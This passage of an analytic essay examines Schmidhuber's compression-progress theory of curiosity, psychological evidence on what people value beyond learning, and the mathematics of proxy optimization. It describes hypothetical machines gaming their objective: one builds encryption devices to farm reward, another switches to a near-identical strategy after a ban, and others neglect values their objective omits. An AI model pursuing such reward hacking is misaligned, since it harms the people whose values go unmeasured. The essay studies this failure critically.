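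A New Atlantis blogger made a related complaint when reporting on Schmidhuber's 2009 talk. Fractals, which short equations can generate, may partly explain why people like Jackson Pollock's drip paintings. But the blogger argued that people admire the painting itself, where the pattern appears in its full, uncompressed form, rather than the equations.

The theory can also explain almost any taste after the fact. If someone enjoys Schönberg, they must have been learning his patterns, and if they don't, the patterns must have been too hard for them. Schmidhuber suggested testing the theory by asking people to predict sequences with hidden patterns and rate how rewarding this felt, to see whether the reward is strongest when their predictions improve fastest. A positive result would show that compression progress is one thing people enjoy. It would not show that compression progress fully explains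 art or jokes, though Schmidhuber claims to explain only their "essential aspects".

### An explanation or a goal for machines

Schmidhuber also recommends the drive for machines. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he wrote that intelligent agents "function or should function" this way. He hoped to put the principle into robots. But a drive that is useful to a robot alongside the tasks people give it is far from being a complete and moral goal.

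Written reports from the time don't support Arbital's claim that Schmidhuber called compression gain the "most moral" objective. Razib Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, called the talk probably his favourite of the conference and mentioned its arguments about novelty and patterns. Neither his report nor the one in The New Atlantis mentions a moral proposal, but both are short and leave out the questions after the talk, so Schmidhuber may have said something of the kind.

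Schmidhuber's other statements make it less likely that he considered compression progress the most moral goal for a machine. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, XiXiDu (2011) asked him whether researchers should first work out how to make AI friendly. He replied with a quotation from one of his own papers, which says that attempts to ensure that all AIs will be provably friendly "seem doomed", and that the survivors will define in hindsight which values are good. If he believed he had found the most moral goal for a machine, he would probably have mentioned it there. In an interview for BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that superintelligent AIs would be interested mostly in each other, much as frogs are interested in other frogs. The phrase "most moral" is probably his critics' interpretation of a theory of human creativity that he also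 thought useful for building machines.

The critics' main objection doesn't depend on the phrase, because it applies to any machine that maximises compression progress, whatever Schmidhuber intended.

### The encrypted stream

According to Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who also spoke at the conference, raised the objection in the questions after the talk. He suggested that an AI with this objective would build devices that choose random secret keys, encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros, and then reveal the keys to the AI. The output of a good cipher looks random without the key, but anyone with the key can recover the original message.

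Suppose the device encrypts a billion zeros with a 256-bit key. The AI records the output, finds no pattern in it, and has to store all billion bits. Then the device displays the key. The AI can now replace the whole record with a short description, which consists of the cipher, the key and the fact that the message was a billion zeros. If a program for the cipher takes 10,000 bits, the AI has made the following progress, ignoring the few dozen bits that state the length of the message:

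1,000,000,000 − 10,000 − 256 = 999,989,744 bits

In the next round the AI already has the cipher, so it needs only the new key and gains 999,999,744 bits. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about five million bits as plain text. Even if an AI could compress novels to nothing, it would need about 200 of them to match one round.

Boredom keeps Schmidhuber's agent away from dark rooms and static, but not from this device. The agent loses interest in data it has no prospect of compressing, but it manages to compress every one of these streams. It also can't get used to them, because each new key makes the next stream as unreadable as the last.

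The device is also close to the best that any agent could do. Suppose an agent's sensors deliver a billion bits an hour, and the agent can always store its observations uncompressed. Its record then grows by at most a billion bits an hour. The agent can't save bits it never had to store, so its progress over a long life can't average more than that. The device gives it all but a few hundred of those bits. Art, science and conversation can't match this, because an experienced agent already knows how to compress much of what it sees and hears, and some of the rest is noise that it will never compress.

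The calculation depends on the agent comparing its old and new programs on the same history. Taking in the scrambled stream therefore carries no penalty, and the agent receives the full reward for simplifying it. A designer could instead subtract every bit added to the agent's record from its reward. Each round with the device would then subtract a billion bits and add back slightly fewer, so the agent would have no reason to use it. But the agent would also have little reason to look at anything else, and once it had simplified its existing records, it would do best by sitting in the dark.

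### The seed and the cost of finding it

Steve Rayhawk raised nearly the same objection in 2009, in a private communication to Moshe Looks, a researcher at Google. Looks published it with an analysis in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). Rayhawk's example uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. The agent records the sequence first and reads the seed afterwards. This is technically almost the same as Yudkowsky's device, since many ciphers combine the message with the output of such a generator, and encrypting zeros prints that output. But Looks uses the example against the theory as an explanation of people, because a longer seed and sequence can make the compression progress arbitrarily large, and most people would still find it very uninteresting.

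Looks points out that the gain depends on how the agent measures the complexity of a description and which descriptions it can find. He considers a seed of n bits and a sequence of 2ⁿ bits.

If only length counts and the agent can use any program, however slow, it can compress the sequence without seeing the seed. It can store roughly the first n bits of the sequence, together with a program that tries every seed until one reproduces them and then prints the rest. This description is about as long as the seed, so learning the seed doesn't compress the sequence further.

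Computing time can also count at one bit per doubling, as in Schmidhuber's speed prior, a formula that favours short, fast programs. Trying all the seeds takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, which count as n + log₂ n bits. Printing the sequence from a known seed takes about 2ⁿ steps, which count as n bits. Learning the seed therefore saves about log₂ n bits, or 8 bits if n is 256.

An agent that can't do the search has to store the entire sequence, so learning the seed saves it nearly all of the 2ⁿ bits.

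No computer could store 2²⁵⁶ bits, so the table shows the same reasoning for a 256-bit seed and a billion-bit sequence, and leaves out the fixed length of the generator program.

| Agent | Bits before seeing the seed | Bits after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can try every seed, pays only for length | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| Can try every seed, pays for length and time | 520 | 286 | 234 |
| Can't try every seed, pays only for length | 1,000,000,000 | 256 | 999,999,744 |

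The agent that counts running time gains 234 bits here instead of 8, because printing a billion bits is much quicker than searching. Searching adds 264 bits for time, and printing adds about 30. Counting time makes almost no difference to an agent that can't search, since it adds about 30 bits both before and after.

A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 10⁵⁴ years to try every seed. Any agent we could build therefore gains nearly a billion bits. Looks reaches the same conclusion in general terms. The pathological behaviour disappears for an agent with unlimited time, but Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited resources.

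People can't try every seed either, yet they don't sit in front of static waiting for someone to tell them the seed. This may be because a person who has watched a billion random dots remembers only that there was some static, and so has nothing to compress when they learn the seed. That would defend the theory as an account of people, but it would mean giving up the theory's first premise, that the agent stores everything. The defence also doesn't apply to a machine designed to store everything.

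### Whether predicting progress helps

In newer work, Herrmann and Schmidhuber advise a learner to give up on data that has stopped yielding discoveries. In their proofs, the learner tries increasingly complex models of the data, and each further bit of complexity without an improvement roughly halves the chance of another improvement. The size and number of earlier improvements hardly affect that chance.

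How many bits a late improvement would save depends on where the data come from. If all strings of the same length are equally likely, it saves only about two bits on average. It saves far more if the data are the output of randomly chosen programs. Suppose the best description so far is 1,000 bits long and the learner has tried every model of up to 200 bits. Another improvement, if there is one, should shorten the description by about 400 bits on average. A prior that also penalises slow programs leaves practically no chance of further progress.

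These results do not rule out Yudkowsky's device. Each stream stagnates until its key arrives, but the device as a whole produces a huge breakthrough in every round. A learner that returned to wherever it had most recently made progress would keep using the device. The proofs also assume that the data come from a fixed random source, whereas an agent that builds the device chooses its data to get the breakthrough.

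The proofs also count the time a short program takes to run, but not the time needed to find it. The program that reproduces an encrypted stream from its key is both short and fast, so by this measure the stream is simple from the start. A learner without the key is nearly a billion bits away from the best possible description, although Herrmann and Schmidhuber think it reasonable to assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to it.

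### Weighting what the agent learns about

Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that progress on books or images of faces would count but progress on a pseudorandom sequence would not. He concedes that this is less elegant, but thinks it may be more practical. He thinks even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience.

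This is plausible as an account of people, since evolution could easily have made human brains care more about faces than about static. But it no longer derives human values from one simple objective. The objective now needs a list of what matters and how much, which a designer would have to take from human values. If the designer gives faces and relationships high weights, the agent's interest in them follows from those weights.

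The weights might not even keep the agent away from secret keys. Arbital warns that when a designer penalises an objective's unwanted optimum, the next-best option is often very similar. For example, a device could show the agent a million pictures of faces, using a secret key to choose the hair, expression and tilt of each head. The progress would count in full because every picture would show a face, and the agent's record would still shrink enormously once the device revealed the key. The same would work with books if a key chose the words.

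### Impatience and usefulness

Looks's second qualification is about how people spread their enjoyment over time. In standard theory, a reward r that is t days away is worth r × γᵗ now, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. An agent that discounts like this never switches its preference between two rewards merely because both have come closer. People and many animals behave more as if the reward were worth r / (1 + t), which economists call hyperbolic discounting.

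For example, suppose someone can choose between 10 units of pleasure in five days and 15 in seven. By the hyperbolic formula, these are worth about 1.7 and 1.9 now, so the person plans to wait for the larger reward. Five days later, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger only 5, so the person takes the smaller one.

Schmidhuber says a viewer should examine an artwork in the order that yields the most new, quickly learnable patterns. Looks replies that a hyperbolic discounter can't do this voluntarily, because they will take the quickest insights first and spoil the rest, like someone who turns to the last page of a detective novel. He suggests people therefore prefer works that control the pace for them, even if a perfectly rational viewer could get more out of something else. Online critics doubted this, because people seem able to take their time over the best art while overindulging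 in junk. If Looks is right, the works people enjoy most are not the ones that offer the most compression progress, even after weighting.

The same critics objected that the drive rewards learning regardless of its use. A student may make rapid progress in the history of an imaginary kingdom and slow progress in organic chemistry. A student driven by compression progress would study the kingdom, even if their living depended on chemistry. In the distant past, most patterns that people could learn quickly may have been useful, but novelists and game designers now make small worlds for people to explore. A capable agent could do better by estimating which knowledge would help with its goals and pursuing that, so there is little reason to expect advanced minds in general to have the drive unless someone builds it in. Schmidhuber defends the drive by appealing to the limits of real learners,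 but those limits matter less as a learner becomes more capable.

### One value among several

Someone could accept all these objections and still think that understanding the world is good in itself, though less important than some other things. Yudkowsky's device shows that compression progress is a bad sole objective, but it could still be one value among several. Schmidhuber's formula allows this because it has a separate term for external reward.

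As a description of people, this is much easier to defend than the claim that everything comes from one quantity. But a machine that simply added the two rewards would still have a problem with the device. Suppose the machine gets a fixed number of points for each person it helps and one point for each bit it saves. If the device yields nearly a billion points an hour, the machine will neglect people whenever helping them yields fewer. The designer could cap the reward for compression, or make each further bit count for less. To set the cap, the designer would need to know how much understanding is worth compared with everything else people care about, and compression progress doesn't measure that.

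## Whether people value information gain, and what else they value

Psychologists have run many experiments similar to the test Schmidhuber proposed, measuring what babies look at, which games adults choose and which chords listeners enjoy. The results show that people care about learning, but also that they sometimes turn down free information, which someone who cared only about learning would not do.

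### What holds a baby's attention

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed animations to seven- and eight-month-old babies and recorded when each baby looked away. In the first experiment, with 42 babies, a box repeatedly opened to reveal a toy or nothing, and the chance of seeing the toy varied between animations. In the second, with 30 babies, toys popped up from behind three boxes in sequences that varied in regularity. The researchers calculated how surprising each event was, in bits, using a statistical model that updated its probabilities as each sequence went on.

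Babies were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising. In the first experiment, they preferred events with about 1.25 bits of surprise, which means a probability of about 42%. According to the fitted models, an event two standard deviations from average surprise was only about 1.2 times as likely as an average event to make a baby look away in the first experiment, but about four times as likely in the second.

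These results suggest that babies don't seek surprise, because they looked away from the most surprising events. The results only indirectly support the idea that babies seek learning, because the model measured surprise, and a baby might look away from a very improbable event simply because it is hard to take in. Poli, Serino and colleagues modelled learning itself in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*. They found that infants' looking depended on how much progress they could make in learning the pattern, but also on how surprising each event was and how predictable the sequence was overall.

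Kidd and colleagues chose boxes and toys because they wanted neutral objects. They accept that inborn preferences can dominate a baby's attention, and suggest that babies may be born seeking out faces and speech, for example. Their experiments therefore show what babies do when the screen shows nothing they especially care about.

### What people choose to learn

In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds played a touchscreen game about finding hidden characters. The children could switch characters whenever they liked, and they favoured those that were newer to them and those that offered more learning progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* reports similar behaviour in adults, who stayed longer wherever they were learning faster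 and were also drawn to novelty.

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 382 adults played four games. Each game had its own family of cartoon monsters, and the player had to guess which of two foods a monster liked. In the easiest game, one visible feature gave the answer. The second game added an irrelevant feature, and the third required players to combine two features. In the fourth, the computer chose the answer at random, so nobody could learn it. After trying all four, everyone played 250 rounds, choosing a game for each. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could about every game and to expect a test. The other 186 could play whatever they liked.

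People told to learn spent 37% of their rounds on the random game, compared with 23% for people free to play as they liked, which is close to the 25% expected by chance. The second group played the easiest game most, at 33% of rounds. Once a player has mastered the easiest game and recognised that the random one is random, there is nothing more to learn from either, so an ideal maximiser of information gain would have switched to other games.

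The researchers then fitted each person's choices with two weights, one for how often the person had recently guessed right in a game and one for how much that success rate was changing. For more than 70% of people, both weights together predicted choices better than either alone. About 64% of the people whose choices mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out games they were bad at.

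This is good evidence that people notice their own progress and act on it, but the average weights suggest that most of them wanted something else more. Among those free to choose, the normalised weight on progress averaged 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.64, so many people must have tended to avoid games in which their results were changing. The weight on success averaged 0.26, so on the whole people preferred games they were already good at. The pay may have encouraged this, since everyone earned one dollar for a session of up to an hour, however they played.

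*Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* found that people looked for information most when the gap in their knowledge was moderate. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* found that people were no less curious about an answer when they expected it to take more time and effort. Curiosity may therefore depend on how much people expect to learn but not on the effort required, in which case a separate mental process would determine whether the answer is worth that effort.

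People also seek information that they cannot use. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) let participants look up the prize from one of two lotteries. Chance alone determined their payment, so looking could not earn them anything. Ten and colleagues cite several studies in which people and other animals sought information for its own sake. This behaviour would be hard to explain if information were only a means to other things.

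### Surprise in music

Music is a good test of theories about learning because researchers can calculate how predictable each chord is. *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* describes a 2019 study in which Cheung and colleagues trained a computer model on about 80,000 chords from pop songs. For each chord, the model estimated how uncertain a listener would be before hearing it and how surprising it would then be. Listeners most enjoyed surprising chords when they had been fairly sure what to expect, and unsurprising chords when they had been unsure.

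For example, suppose a listener gives one chord a 90% chance of coming next and ten others a 1% chance each. Any of those ten would carry 6.6 bits of surprise. In a less predictable passage, the most likely chord might have a 25% chance and carry 2 bits. A listener might enjoy both, so pleasure can't depend on surprise alone. *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* follows earlier work by the same researchers that found the same pattern with melodies. They suggest that people enjoy forming and testing hypotheses about the music. This fits a theory based on learning, though neither uncertainty nor surprise measures how much the listener learned.

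Other findings fit less well with the idea that people value information gain. In *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness*, surprises in three real pieces of music were associated with decreases in pleasantness as well as increases. In *Bodily maps of uncertainty and surprise in musical chord progression*, listeners rated a sequence that was predictable throughout higher than one that began with an uncertain, surprising passage and then became predictable, even though the first sequence gave them less to learn.

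### Choosing not to know

For *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero had representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain interviewed at home about whether they would want to know about ten events in their lives. The table shows eight of the German results. Where the figures don't add up to 100%, the rest were uncertain or, for the baby question, would leave the decision to their partner.

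| Would you want to know ... | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% | 4.0% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% | 4.2% |
| as a newlywed, whether you will divorce? | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| the result of a football match you are watching on a recording? | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% | 6.8% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| whether a sapphire you can't return is genuine, for €50? | 48.6% | 51.4% |
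| the sex of your baby before birth? | 40.3% | 43.4% |

The Spanish results were similar. Only about 1% of people in either country wanted to know everything on the list.

If someone were equally likely to die on any day of the next fifty years, learning the date would give them about 14 bits of information. It would also help them decide how much to save and when to stop working. Information gain and practical value both favour knowing, yet nearly nine in ten people did not want to know. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero think they expected to regret hearing bad news.

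The football match raises a different problem for the theory. If the two teams and a draw are equally likely, hearing the result yields 1.58 bits. But the match determines the result, so watching it afterwards yields 1.58 bits less than it would have done:

information from the result + information from then watching the match = information from watching the match alone

Someone who only wanted to maximise total information gain would not mind hearing the result beforehand, as long as they still watched the match. Someone who also preferred to learn things sooner would ask for the result. Three quarters of the Germans wanted the friend to keep quiet, so they cared about how the information arrived. The same reasoning applies to the baby and the Christmas presents, because the parents and the children will find out anyway.

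The survey is a limited measure of curiosity because Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero deliberately picked events that people might not want to know about, and nobody had to act on their answer. But people also avoid information in real life. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that nobody told him his genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease. After East Germany's secret police files became public in 1991, more than half of the people who thought there was a file on them never read it, according to an estimate in *Uncertainty about paternity*. Some feared learning which friends or relatives had spied on them.

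A person can value information and still decline it because something else matters more. *Would You Want to Know?* (Sharot and Sunstein, 2020) describes three effects that people weigh: how the information will make them feel, whether it will help them act, and how it will change their understanding of the world. Sunstein's mother decided not to tell his father that he had a fatal brain tumour. The news would have made him miserable, and he could have done nothing about it. Sharot, by contrast, immediately accepted a genetic test during pregnancy, although she had no idea what she would do with the result.

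*Individual differences in information-seeking* tested this account on 80 people. They wanted information more when they thought it would be useful, when they expected to feel better for knowing it, and when it concerned something they often thought about. The three effects were similar in size (0.114, 0.123 and 0.091 in the statistical model). Even the third doesn't measure information gain, because people can often think about something they already understand.

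### A model of beauty with two terms

Researchers who build mathematical models of taste have also found a use for something besides learning. Brielmann and Dayan (2022), in *A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value*, treat an observer as having a model of the world that assigns a probability to everything the observer might see or hear. The aesthetic value of an object has two parts:

aesthetic value = immediate reward + change in expected future reward

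The immediate reward is the logarithm of the probability that the observer's model assigns to the object. It measures fluency, or how easily the observer takes the object in. It is the negative of surprise, so this part of the formula favours familiar objects. Schmidhuber calls a similar quantity beauty, but his agent is rewarded only when beauty increases, while Brielmann and Dayan's observer continues to enjoy an object that is already easy to take in.

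The second part of the formula accounts for learning. Each object the observer meets shifts the observer's model slightly towards it, which makes similar objects easier to take in later. This raises expected future reward if the observer will meet many such objects, but lowers it if the object is unusual, because the model then fits later objects less well. Information gain is never negative, so even the formula's learning term differs from information gain. It rewards learning about what the observer expects to encounter, which has much the same effect as Looks's proposal to weight data by importance.

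In slides for a 2021 talk on the model, Brielmann and Dayan set out the facts they wanted it to explain. People like things that are familiar and easy to process. They also get bored and like things they can learn from, yet they repeatedly choose the same experiences. Those repeated choices would be hard to explain with a formula that contained only learning. In simulations, a simple version of the model reproduced how existing beauty ratings vary with exposure, complexity and symmetry. This is encouraging, but a model with two terms can fit existing data more easily than a model with one, so predicting new data would be a stronger test. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026) continues this line of work with an account of fluency in how people see faces.

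Brielmann and Dayan derive both terms from a single task, perceiving and predicting the world well. If their model reduces taste to one thing, that thing is good prediction rather than information gain, because an observer can enjoy predicting well without learning anything. The model also covers only aesthetic value.

### Holding learning fixed

Philosophers have a more direct way of finding out whether people value only one thing. They imagine two situations that are equal in that thing and differ in something else, and ask whether one is better. If V depended only on information gain, then for any two outcomes a and b,

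U(a) = U(b) would imply V(a) = V(b)

A single pair with equal information gain and unequal value is enough to refute this.

The method grew out of the isolation test, which the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore used in 1903. To decide whether something is good in itself, Moore imagined it existing alone and asked whether it would still be good. He concluded that knowledge has little or no value by itself but adds a great deal to larger wholes, such as the appreciation of a beautiful thing that really exists. One weakness of the test, then, is that it can overlook things that are worthless alone but add value to a larger whole.

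W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, avoided this problem in 1930 by comparing whole worlds. He imagined two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious people. Since the virtuous world seems better, pleasure can't be the only good. He argued for the value of knowledge in the same way. If two worlds have equal virtue and pleasure, but people in one understand nature far better, that world seems better too. Ross therefore gives some support to the view that learning is good in itself, but he denies that it is the only such good.

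In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, while they floated in a tank without knowing it. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not merely have the experience of doing them. A similar machine could teach its user the laws of one invented universe after another, much faster than anyone learns in ordinary life. An agent that maximised only information gain would plug in for life. Many people would enjoy the machine for an afternoon, but few would give up their families for it.

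These comparisons rely on people's reactions to situations that are hard to imagine. Someone who refuses Nozick's machine may worry that it will break down, or may just be attached to the life they have. Someone who pictures Ross's vicious world may doubt that its inhabitants are as happy as those of the virtuous one. The best cases for testing whether people value information gain are therefore ordinary ones that require little imagination.

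### A friend, a song and a cruel experiment

People do not replace their friends when those friends become predictable. After thirty years, someone can predict most of what an old friend will say, and would learn much more from an evening with a well-travelled stranger. If a skilled actor took the friend's place and said exactly the same things, and nobody ever found out, the person's beliefs would change by the same amount, so information gain would be the same. Most people would still rather spend the evening with the friend, and would feel cheated by the actor if they knew.

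People replay songs they have heard a hundred times, though they learn almost nothing from doing so. By information gain alone, replaying such a song is worth about as much as sitting in silence, and less than playing a song from an unfamiliar tradition. Brielmann and Dayan's fluency term accounts for part of the attraction, and some of the rest has little to do with the notes. *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* points out that music also gives pleasure through memories and associations.

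Adding a term for comfort or pleasure, as the friend and the song might suggest, would not be enough to fix the theory. Linguists would learn a great deal from the cruel experiment of raising a group of babies who never heard any language, to see whether they invented one. Suppose that a harmless computer simulation could produce the same data. The two studies would have equal information gain, but nobody would think them equally good. If the study with real babies yielded even one extra bit, a maximiser of information gain would choose it. That choice would be wrong whether or not the researchers enjoyed the work.

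These cases refute only the claim that people care about nothing except information gain. V could depend on many things and still be highest where U is highest. But the cruel experiment makes this hard to believe, because an agent that maximises learning has a reason to run it, and people have a strong reason to rule it out.

### What a monist can reply

People can learn more in these cases than it seems. A listener may notice a new detail in the bass line on the hundredth hearing, and an old friend's mood is never completely predictable. A monist, someone who thinks there is only one basic value, can point to this learning, but it explains people's choices only if they learn more than they would from the alternatives. If they would get fifty bits of information from an evening with the friend and five thousand from an evening with a stranger, information gain does not explain why they choose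 the friend.

Some theorists go further and describe every preference in terms of prediction. Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors approach art through predictive processing, a theory of the brain that they say "has no conventional concept of rewards, goals or values". On this theory, caring about a friend might amount to a deep expectation of having the friend around. This may be a good account of the brain, but using it to predict what people will choose requires knowing which expectations they hold most firmly, and a list of those would look a lot like a list of their values.

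The monist's second reply is that friendship and kindness eventually lead to more learning. Lonely people may fall ill and stop learning, and nobody would volunteer for research if scientists were known to torture children. Refusing to hear terrible news might also leave a person better able to learn other things. These effects are real and probably explain why a sensible learner would behave decently much of the time.

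Long-run gains in information do not explain what people value when they have no long run. Someone with a day to live will learn almost nothing they can build on, and their friends may learn nothing from a last visit. If people valued friendship for the learning it produces over time, the visit would have lost most of its point, but people in that position usually want it more. This explanation also makes decency depend on facts about learning. If a harmful experiment could be kept secret forever, or if solitude turned out to be best for study, the reasons for kindness and friendship would disappear.

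The monist's best reply is that people might first have valued friendship and music as means to learning, and later come to love them for their own sake. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher, observed a similar change with money, which people first want for what it buys and some end up wanting for itself. Such a history would explain why someone values a last visit or an old song when there is nothing more to learn from it. Other histories are also possible, since evolution rewarded surviving and raising children, and learning was only one way to do that.

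Even if the history is right, it only explains how people came to value friendship, which they now value for itself. Mill's miser likewise wants money for itself, whatever first made him want it. A machine built to maximise information gain would not have gone through that history, so it would treat a friend only as a means to information.

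## Where the optimum of an objective lies

People value friends and songs for more than what they learn from them, but a maximiser of learning might still provide both, because two objectives can measure different things and have the same best option. Whether they do depends on both the objectives and the feasible set, which contains the options available. Mathematicians know a good deal about where in that set the best option tends to lie.

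### Why everything goes to one thing

Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide among human art (x), human comfort (y) and machines that churn out puzzles (z). A unit spent on art teaches it 1 bit, a unit spent on puzzles teaches it 5, and a unit spent on comfort teaches it nothing:

U = x + 5z, where x + y + z = 100 and none of the three is negative

Moving a unit from art to puzzles always gains 4 bits, and moving one from comfort to puzzles always gains 5. The machine therefore moves every unit to puzzles, so z = 100.

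The feasible set here is a triangle whose corners are all art, all comfort and all puzzles. A linear objective U, in which each extra unit of something always adds the same amount, has an optimum at a corner of any bounded region with flat sides. From any point inside the region, the machine can move in at least one direction without lowering U. Because U is linear, the machine can continue in that direction until it reaches a side, and then follow the side to a corner, still without lowering U.

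When the only constraint is a total budget, every corner spends the whole budget on one thing. If a machine divided a budget among all eighteen entries on Frankena's list to maximize its points, and each entry earned a fixed number of points per unit, it would fund only the entry that earned the most. Unless there was a tie for first, this would happen even if the entries earned nearly equal points per unit.

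Diminishing returns make the answer less extreme. Suppose instead that

U = 10√x + 50√z

At the optimum, the last unit of art must add as much to U as the last unit of puzzles. Otherwise, the machine would move a unit from one to the other. That requires 5/√x = 25/√z, so z = 25x, which gives x ≈ 3.8 and z ≈ 96.2. Art now gets a little, but comfort still gets nothing because it doesn't appear in U.

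Information gain often has diminishing returns. An agent learns far less about a coin's bias from the second million tosses than from the first, so if it could study many unrelated subjects, it would divide its time among them. This is a reasonable argument that a wish to learn leads to some variety, though only in what the agent studies. The argument is weaker for compression progress, because the returns from Yudkowsky's encryption device hardly diminish from one round to the next. An agent maximising compression progress would therefore devote all its resources to the device.

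### Minimums, penalties and bans

A designer who dislikes these answers could require the machine to spend at least 20 units on art. With the square-root formula, the machine then spends exactly 20, because another unit of art would add about 1.1 bits and another unit of puzzles about 2.8. The table shows what happens as the designer adds requirements.

| Objective and rules | Art | Comfort | Puzzles | U |
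|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 5z | 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| 10√x + 50√z | 3.8 | 0 | 96.2 | 510 |
| The same, with at least 20 units of art | 20 | 0 | 80 | 492 |
| The same, with at least 20 units each of art and comfort | 20 | 20 | 60 | 432 |

Arbital calls this tendency edge instantiation. The optimum of an objective other than V is likely to be "strange, weird, and extreme" by the standards of V. When a designer sets a limit, the optimum tends to lie exactly on it, so the outcome depends on where the limit is and how well the designer defined the thing it protects. For example, a machine that must provide 20 units of art will provide the 20 units that take the fewest resources and still meet its definition of art.

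Penalties work no better in the linear case. If the designer subtracts p bits for each unit of puzzles, the machine puts everything into puzzles when p is below 4 and everything into art when p is above 4. When p is exactly 4, every split between puzzles and art scores the same. No penalty makes the machine prefer a mixture, and comfort gets nothing whatever the value of p.

The designer could also ban puzzle machines. But suppose the machine could build riddle machines, which teach 4.9 bits per unit and which nobody had noticed because puzzles were slightly better. After the ban, the machine spends all 100 units on riddles and loses only 10 bits out of 500. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. It happens because, if U changes gradually from one option to the next, options just outside the banned region score almost as well as those inside it. A ban leads to art only if it covers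 everything that beats art, so the designer has to know all of those options. Arbital also describes the opposite approach, which is to let the machine search only within a conservative set of approved policies. That may be much safer, but then the good result comes largely from the approval and not from U.

Small mistakes in an objective can also move its optimum a long way, just as a penalty of 4.1 instead of 3.9 moves the whole budget from puzzles to art. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example that resembles Mill's miser. An agent can stay at a stepping stone or go on to its real goal, which gives a large reward but is followed by a long wait. If the objective gives even a small reward for being at the stepping stone, the best policy is to stay there forever.

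### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In these examples, comfort got nothing unless a rule required it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this happens under fairly general conditions. It describes the world by a list of attributes, such as how much art or comfort it contains. V rises with every attribute, but U depends on only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and raising any attribute uses resources. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and rises with every attribute.

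Under these assumptions, if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from U is at its lowest value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that U includes. That would raise U, so the state would not be final.

The final state could still be good if the losses are small, but a further theorem gives a condition under which they are large. The condition is that, for every level of V, the feasible states that reach that level form a compact set when the attributes' minimum values are ignored. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. If the condition holds, the machine will eventually push V below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing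 returns are enough to satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions. Diminishing returns therefore make it harmful to leave something out of U, as well as leading to variety among the things in it.

Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose no score can fall below zero, and the site starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, so V is 16. The designers tell the machine to maximise U, which is revenue plus engagement. If it raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, it passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where V is 20, the highest possible. It then continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where V is 14.1. Anyone who checked before the scores reached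 5 would have found U and V rising together.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold even when the world doesn't get worse. Suppose we care about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, with V = x + y and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.3 of each, so V is about 6.6. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started at 3 and 3, V has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. If it started at 2 and 2, V has risen from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty could fall by only 2 while happiness rose by about 2.25. The condition holds in both cases. It is too strong because it rules out any V with a lower limit, although maximising the wrong thing can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

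Neth proposes two replacements. If every state that is best by V keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, then a machine that maximises U will not reach any of the best states. If, in addition, some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today, the machine will make the world worse than it is today. Suppose U measures learning and omits comfort. Many people would say that no world without comfort would be better than the present one, however much its inhabitants knew.

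A better defense of the learning objective is to deny that the omitted attributes use up resources. For example, removing friendship might free up no resources if scientists need it to keep learning. In that case, resource use does not rise with friendship, and the theorem does not apply. But the machine would then provide friendship only until the resources needed for more of it would produce more learning elsewhere. A machine that can learn without human scientists might provide none. Omitted attributes can also be neglected even if they use no resources. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), if another policy scores equally well on an agent's objective but does better on something the objective omits, the agent's policy is not optimal under the complete objective.

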